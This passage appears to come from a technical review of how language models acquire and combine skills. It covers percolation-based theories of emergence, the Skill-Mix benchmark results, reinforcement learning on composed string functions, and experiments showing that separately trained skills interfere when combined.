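*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, by Liao, Chang and Hong, adds a learning process to Arora and Goyal's graph of skills and texts. The number of training texts per skill drives the transition. The simplest learner picks up a skill whenever that skill is the only unfamiliar one in a text. Other texts that need this skill then have one fewer unfamiliar skill, so some of them can now teach the learner another. Decoders for certain error-correcting codes recover lost data in the same way, using each check with only one missing piece to fill in that piece.

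Let R be the number of texts per skill, d the average number of skills per text, and q the share of skills still unlearned at the end. A text can teach a skill if all its other skills are familiar, which has probability exp(−dq). Each skill appears in dR texts on average, so

q = exp(−dR × exp(−dq))

With three skills per text, this equation gives a jump in the share of skills learned. The learner acquires about a third of all skills at one text per skill and 93% at 1.1, and its failure rate on new texts falls from 86% to 18%. The giant component, by contrast, grows continuously from zero.

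The position of this threshold depends on details that nobody can measure in a real model. With five skills per text, the simplest learner needs about 2.5 texts per skill, but one that can learn two unfamiliar skills at once needs only 0.6.

Liao, Chang and Hong then link any two learned skills that occur in the same text and ask when these links form a giant component. If texts need only one skill on average, the learner acquires skills gradually, but the learned skills form a giant component only once there are about 1.5 texts per skill. If texts need five skills on average, the learner acquires most skills and connects them at the same point. Liao, Chang and Hong also extend the model to specialist skills that build on basic ones, and find that training on specialist texts achieves little until the learner has passed the threshold for basic skills.

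Nayak and Varshney make training compute the control variable. In their framework, the number of concepts a language model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, and it learns them from texts by the same process of elimination. Skills have levels of difficulty. Two skills at the same level become linked once enough pairs of their underlying concepts have occurred together in training and the model has all the prerequisite skills. In their numerical example, the hardest of 100 levels requires about 1,100 such pairs. Each level has its own giant component, which appears when the skills at that level average one link each.

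Nayak and Varshney use this model to compare definitions of emergence. Under Arora and Goyal's definition, larger tuples emerge as their error rates drop below a chosen limit, which involves no phase transition. The abstract-learner theory has a phase transition, but it depends on the number of texts per skill, whereas Wei and colleagues defined emergence by model size. Nayak and Varshney's own definition has a phase transition as models grow. They accept Schaeffer and colleagues' point that the choice of score matters, but argue that the underlying ability to combine skills can still cross a real threshold.

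They also explain why scores sometimes stop rising. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's tasks need skills around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95. As models grow, the score climbs to about 40%, levels off, then climbs to about 80% and levels off again. If the levels are instead spread evenly around a single average, the score rises smoothly without these plateaus. Nayak and Varshney take a plateau as a sign that another rise may follow, but a score can also level off because the remaining questions are faulty or need something that scale does not provide.

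Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add inference compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, by treating reasoning as a random search through learned skills. As with retries, more searching helps only if training has produced a path to find. Their equations also reproduce a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so the gain is gradual even though the network being searched may have formed abruptly.

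### Whether paths between skills are enough

Nayak and Varshney assume that a model that has seen skill A combined with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. The giant component matters only if this works over long paths. In a random network of 1,000 skills with two links each, two connected skills are typically about ten links apart. If each link worked 95% of the time, a ten-link chain would work only about 60% of the time.

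Experiments suggest that combining even two facts can be difficult for models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to answer new two-fact questions only when training included more than about 5.4 combined examples for each individual fact. A set of questions built from Wikipedia had only about 0.5. When researchers raised the ratio to 6.25, a model could answer new combinations of facts it had already practised combining, but not of facts it had only seen individually. There may be a threshold, but reaching it requires much more than a path connecting the facts.

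*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) proposes a stricter kind of link, which connects two inputs only if the training data show at least k times that they are interchangeable. The paper predicts that a model will answer reliably only on inputs that these links connect to training examples. Raising k removes links, so whether the same data connect most inputs or only a few may depend on k.

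Real skills are also unlikely to be linked at random. Some, such as basic grammar, occur with almost everything. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) gives a formula for the share of a network's links that must be present before a giant component appears:

φ = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Here k is a node's number of links in the full network, and the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. In a random network with an average of two links per node, φ is 50%. If 1% of nodes have 100 links and the rest have one, the average is still about two, but φ is only 2%. Widely used skills could therefore connect part of the network very early in training, before the sudden gains the theory is meant to explain.

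### An experiment with an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related theory in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, using a language they designed. In physics, percolation is the formation of a large cluster as links accumulate. The language had a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Its rules determined which entities and properties could go together, much as a telephone can ring but not walk. The researchers trained a small language model on new sentences at every step, so it rarely saw the same sentence twice.

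The model learned in three phases. It mastered the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy in choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects rose abruptly from almost nothing to nearly perfect. Its accuracy in choosing descriptions for entities stayed only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes until about 10,000 steps, then began to improve and eventually reached 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the training sentences would have given about 15%, and 20% at most, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen. Its ability to unscramble sentences and to write sentences containing given words improved shortly after the second and third phases began.

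Lubana and colleagues explain the third phase by percolation. The nodes are entities and properties, a link joins an entity to a property when the model has seen them together, and the control variable is the amount of training. If "man" and "lawyer" share one property, the model can infer that they belong to the same class and share others. With E entities and K properties, the giant component appears at about √(E × K) links, which here is about 4,000, or one in every 4,000 possible pairs.

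The theory predicts that the transition point is proportional to the square root of the number of properties, K, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. In the experiments, the rises for different values of K lined up when the researchers divided the number of training steps by √K, as predicted.

The theory explained other results less well. The start of unscrambling scaled with K to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The transition in descriptions also came later than a simple count of links implies. If the model had seen even one new pair per step, it would have passed 4,000 links well before step 10,000, and each step included many sentences. Perhaps seeing a pair once seldom creates a lasting link.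 But if every link required seeing the pair twice, the transition should have scaled with K to the power 0.75, which is not what they found.

### Distinguishing a threshold from multiplied gains

A transition point that moves in a regular way does not prove percolation, because under the multiplication rule with a power-law error rate, longer tasks also shift the curve by a power of their length without changing its shape. Lubana and colleagues' experiment supports percolation because percolation theory predicted the exponent of one half in advance, whereas the multiplication rule would have to fit it afterwards.

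A better test is whether the start of the rise sharpens as the system grows. At one link per node, the largest cluster contains roughly 10% of a network of 1,000 nodes but 1% of a network of a million. So the start of the rise becomes a sharper corner in larger networks, although the curve beyond it keeps its shape. By contrast, adding steps to a task that already has many barely narrows the rise. Researchers could keep the number of skills per task fixed, increase the number of skills in the language, and check whether the corner keeps sharpening. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* describes another sign, which is that the average size of the clusters outside the giant component peaks at the threshold.

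*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applied tests of this kind to grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. It plotted a statistic that physicists use to locate phase transitions, and the curves for systems of different sizes crossed near the same point. Fluctuations near that point also kept growing with system size instead of levelling off, which favours a real transition over a smooth change. However, the tests were run on a small experimental system learning addition, not on a network of skills.

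Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) ran the closest test in a general-purpose language model. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid the model could not see, then gave Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B a long list of the words visited on a random walk across it. The model had to continue the list with a neighbouring word. Its accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster as the list grew longer, and the turning point followed a power law in the size of the grid. Remembering which words had appeared could not alone explain the curve.

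Park and colleagues suggest that the turning point comes when the model has seen enough of the grid to connect most of it. They call the analogy with percolation "still loose" because their grids were small, and a proper test would need grids that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. The experiment varied the length of the prompt, so it provides little evidence about abilities that appear as developers train larger models. A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), found that models often cannot use such a map flexibly even when their internal representations reflect it.

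Nobody appears to have shown that a network of skills crosses a sharpening threshold while a large language model trains on ordinary text. This would be hard to show, because researchers cannot list the skills in ordinary text or vary their number while keeping everything else the same.

Sudden gains during training can also have other causes. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, and earlier on average in larger models, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. If the connections in the training data had set the timing, it should have been about the same in those runs.

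The jumps coincided with changes in attention. When the researchers took a model saved just before a jump and copied in the attention patterns of 16 components from just after it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. The bottleneck was therefore learning which parts of the text to attend to. But these were narrow tasks in small models, and percolation could still matter for tasks that combine many skills.

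In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that training runs at a single model size split into successes and failures. Their addition experiments also showed a minimum number of layers, below which no model learned to handle longer sums than it had trained on. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most still failed, and the typical run succeeded only at a larger size. A graph with one run per model size may therefore show a jump well above the minimum size at which a model can learn the skill.

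## Measuring whether models combine skills

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that larger models can combine larger sets of skills. In 2023 they and four colleagues built a test of this prediction, *Skill-Mix*, in which a model must write a short text that shows k randomly chosen skills on a random topic. The 101 skills, such as metaphor and simple logical deduction, all appear in Wikipedia, so every model has probably seen them in training. The 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling, are uncommon enough that few training texts combine them with a given set of skills. The text may have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence.

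One task asked for three sentences about duelling that showed a metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and an argument from what is true of most members of a group. In GPT-4's answer, a duellist said victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall to the ground. The duellist also claimed to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. GPT-4 used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check its answer. The test's designers spent an average of more than seven minutes on a task with four skills.

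A second model grades the text, and the designers spot-checked its grades. The grader gives one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping within the length limit. The tested model writes three texts for each set of skills, and only the best counts. The table shows how often six of the ten models earned full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
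|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Seven of the ten models scored 5% or less at k = 3. GPT-4's score fell more slowly, and most of its failures were near misses. At k = 5, its best texts showed 86% of the required skills on average, close to the 87% expected if every failed text had lacked exactly one skill. From k = 2 to k = 6, GPT-4's average share of required skills fell only from 96% to 84%, so the steep fall in full marks comes largely from all-or-nothing scoring.

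Counting only the best of three texts for each set of skills raises the scores. GPT-4 scored 36% at k = 5, so between 12% and 36% of its individual texts earned full marks. The share would be 12% if only one of the three texts earned full marks in each successful set, and 36% if all three did.

### How many combinations were new

*Skill-Mix* also estimates how many of GPT-4's successful combinations could have appeared in its training data. The designers first removed the 17 most common skills. On average, each remaining skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, a corpus of 50 billion sentences should contain a given topic with a given set of five skills about

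0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07 times

At most 7% of such combinations would then be in the corpus. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the remaining sets under stricter grading. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about 40% of its successes would be on combinations absent from it. At k = 6 the expected count is 0.001 and GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all its successes would be on absent combinations.

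The six-skill result is stronger evidence than the five-skill result. Only about 40 of the 100 five-skill sets contain none of the common skills, so a 12% success rate means about five successes, too few to show that the true rate is above 7%. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, also estimated that a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would contain 11% of five-skill combinations, and noted that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The designers checked whether skills occur independently only for pairs. Texts rich in rhetoric may contain many of the skills at once, which would make larger combinations more common than the formula implies.

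Developers have since replaced all these models, and nobody appears to have published *Skill-Mix* scores for today's leading ones. *Skill Neologisms* used the test in 2026, but only with a 3-billion-parameter model and two skills. The 2023 scores show how success fell as k increased for older models, but not how many skills a current model can combine.

### Learning to combine from small examples

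Zhao, Kaur and colleagues asked whether a small model could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write texts showing one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and trained two smaller models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, which included logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, appeared only in texts with one skill.

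The table shows LLaMA-2-13B's scores on random sets drawn from all 101 skills.

| Skills per training text | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 88% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two | 96% | 51% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| One to three | 96% | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success on single skills but hardly changed its success on pairs. Under the multiplication rule, 88% success on single skills implies 77% on pairs. Allowing for the best-of-three scoring could lower that prediction to 59%, still more than twice the observed 27%. Part of the shortfall comes from the length limit, which is one sentence whether the model must show one skill or two.

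The models in the last two rows scored the same on single skills, but the one trained on texts combining three skills did much better on sets of three, four and five. Having more data does not by itself explain the difference, since a model trained on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of them with three skills, scored 11% at k = 4, while one trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills scored 1%.

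The improvement also extended to skills the models had never practised together. On sets of three held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B's from 8% to 49%. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. The models may also have learned how to do well on this test, since every training text was a successful answer to it and showed how to fit several skills into very few sentences.

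### Reinforcement learning on combinations

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without showing it worked examples of the combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or removing characters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. Llama-3.1-8B first learned each function separately. The researchers then trained it on one group of functions, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on combinations from another group.

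When this second stage used only single functions, the model reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs, where the multiplication rule predicts 81%. When it used pairs, the model reached 64% on new pairs, about 30% on chains of three functions and 15% on chains of four. What it learned therefore carried over to longer chains, though each extra function roughly halved its success. Most of its remaining failures (55%) were mistakes about what a single function does. Fine-tuning the model on correct worked answers to the same pairs, without reinforcement learning, gave only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three.

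The ability also transferred to Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training on string functions raised accuracy on harder Countdown problems to 35%, provided the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose better among answers it could already produce. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the model before this training rarely solved even with many more attempts, which is hard to explain as better choice among the earlier model's answers.

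However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved and could therefore learn from.

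Researchers agree more that training models on separate skills is not enough to make them combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they mostly failed when a problem needed two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, and that the benefit in the other direction is smaller.

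The difficulty of combining skills can depend on how they are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the expressions that models found in Countdown. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones such as a + (b × (c − d)), although both use three operations.

### When combinations appear during training

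Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed that a combination seems to appear suddenly because a model must first learn all its parts. Suppose a model has a probability q of learning each ability in any unit of time, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n abilities by time t is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

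With q = 1%, the model has a 63% chance of having learned one particular ability after 100 units of time, but only a 1% chance of having learned all ten abilities that a task requires. After 300 units, the chances are 95% and 60%.

| Abilities needed | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 |
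| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 |

When a task needs more abilities, the rise in success takes slightly longer, but it follows a long period with almost no success and so takes up a smaller part of the total time. This makes it look much sharper, which is how Okawa and colleagues describe it. The rise really is steeper on a logarithmic time axis, since reaching 90% success takes 22 times as long as reaching 10% when a task needs one ability, but only 1.8 times as long when it needs a hundred. Extra steps would only shift the curve if errors followed a power law in compute, but here the chance that an ability is still missing falls exponentially with time, which is faster than any power law.

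To test the idea, the researchers trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw shapes that varied in form, colour and size. The models saw four of the eight possible combinations. By the fourth pass through the data, they drew roughly the right shapes and sizes but kept using red, the most common colour. They didn't draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, until around the fortieth pass, when the ability appeared suddenly.

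The experiment supports the formula less than the paper's title suggests. The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so multiplication was already part of the measure. The jump also came mostly from colour, which the model learned last, so it is closer to a single bottleneck than to many abilities improving together.

Liu and colleagues found that language models usually learn combined tasks no earlier than their parts, but in 19 of 76 cases a model learned the combined task before one of its parts. In three cases it learned the combined task before both parts, and all three involved giving the first letter of a word.

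Models usually succeed at the separate tasks before the combined one, but this order is weak evidence on whether combining is difficult in itself, because the multiplication rule also predicts it. A model that does each of two tasks correctly 80% of the time should do both 64% of the time, and it would need about 89% on each to reach 80% on the combination. Exceptions to this order are more informative. If a model succeeds at the combined task before one of its parts, it may be solving the combined task another way, or the separate test of that part may be harder for some unrelated reason.

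The result also depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed accuracy threshold with a fraction of each model's own best score, the order in which models learned tasks became substantially less consistent from model to model. A weak model can get close to its low best score early without being able to do the task.

### Skills that interfere with each other

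*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) directly compares joint accuracy with the product of the separate accuracies. The researchers kept each model's parameters fixed and taught it new skills through soft prompts, which are blocks of learned numbers inserted into the input as if they were words. They separately trained six skills for changing strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328.

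Two skills interfere when a model's accuracy at applying one and then the other in a single response is significantly below the product of its accuracies on each skill alone. To count a pair as interfering, the researchers required this in at least two of three repetitions of the training. All 27 ordered pairs interfered on all four models tested. Average joint accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%. When the model instead wrote down the result of the first skill and applied the second in a separate call, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

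A second set of skills edited the name or total in a record. The researchers kept only pairs in which each skill worked at least 90% of the time alone. If combining the skills had left those accuracies unchanged, both edits would have been right at least 80% of the time, however the errors overlapped. The actual averages were between 1.1% and 7.6%, so at least one skill must have been much less accurate when combined with the other.

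Part of the problem was the distance between a skill's soft prompt and the digits. An empty gap of 20 positions was enough to make 63 of 66 trained skills fail. After the researchers trained the skills to tolerate random material in that gap, every skill scored 100% alone on the smallest model, but the median accuracy on pairs was still 0.3%.

Skills did combine with the partners they were trained with. When the researchers trained each skill beside fixed versions of the others, median accuracy on pairs reached 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. When they replaced those partners with separately trained versions of the same operations, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though each replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. The skills had adapted to particular versions of their partners rather than to the operations themselves.

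Retraining a skill to work in combination with another can also make it worse on its own. After the researchers retrained one skill on eight examples of a combination, its median accuracy alone was between 1% and 23%. Training on the original task as well kept it between 89% and 99%. But the retraining hardly helped with combinations involving other skills. In the one set of skills tested, accuracy was 90.4% on the retrained pairs and 10.4% on pairs that included a skill left out of the training.

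*Skill Neologisms* reported that separately learned skills of this kind can combine without joint training. The newer study repeated that test on the same model. Accuracy was 12.5–13.6% when the skills came in one order and 44.0–89.8% in the other, a difference that averaging over both orders hides.

These experiments used artificial tasks and models with at most 7 billion parameters, which did not write out their reasoning. Skills that a model learns together in ordinary training have more opportunity to become compatible. The success of separate calls also suggests a remedy for agents. They can often write down an intermediate result, which turns a combination of skills into a sequence of steps.

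### How far the parts predict the combination

The table compares success on pairs with what the multiplication rule predicts. Its first two predictions are ranges because of the best-of-three scoring.

| Model and training | Single skills | Pairs: predicted | Pairs: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, texts with one skill (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues) | 88% | 59–77% | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, texts with one to three skills (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues) | 96% | 82–92% | 65% |
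| Llama-3.1-8B, single string functions (Yuan and colleagues) | about 90% | about 81% | below 25% |
| Soft prompts trained separately, smallest model (*When Skills Fail to Compose*) | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Soft prompts tested with their training partners, same model (*When Skills Fail to Compose*) | at least 90% | at least 81% | 98% |

All five models did well on single skills, but their success on pairs ranged from almost none to almost perfect. Whether a model had practised combining skills predicted its success on pairs much better than its accuracy on single skills did. The order in which models learn tasks suggests that a model will usually fail to combine skills if it fails at them individually, but doing well on each skill does not ensure that it can combine them.

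The grader can change the scores as much as training does. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own texts at k = 2, it gave full marks to 90% of sets, while GPT-4 gave them to 28%. Claude 3 Opus gave the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B 57% at k = 3 and GPT-4 gave it 33%, though training raised the model's scores under both graders. Human grades are not an easy standard to check against either, because five researchers who graded some of the *Skill-Mix* texts differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. Small changes in the grading rules also affect scores. Giving no point for a skill that the text names lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score at k = 3 from 20% to 10%, but GPT-4's only from 68% to 63%.

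The choice of skills has a similar effect. After training on literary and rhetorical combinations, LLaMA-2-13B scored 24% on sets of three of those skills and 37% on sets of three held-out ones, probably because the held-out skills are easier to combine. In the record-editing experiment, when researchers gave the largest model written instructions instead of soft prompts, it did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different parts of the record. The edits still interfered with each other in all six pairs that changed the same total, where the order of the edits matters. The model would therefore appear to combine skills well on a test of mostly independent edits and poorly on a test of edits that depend on each other.
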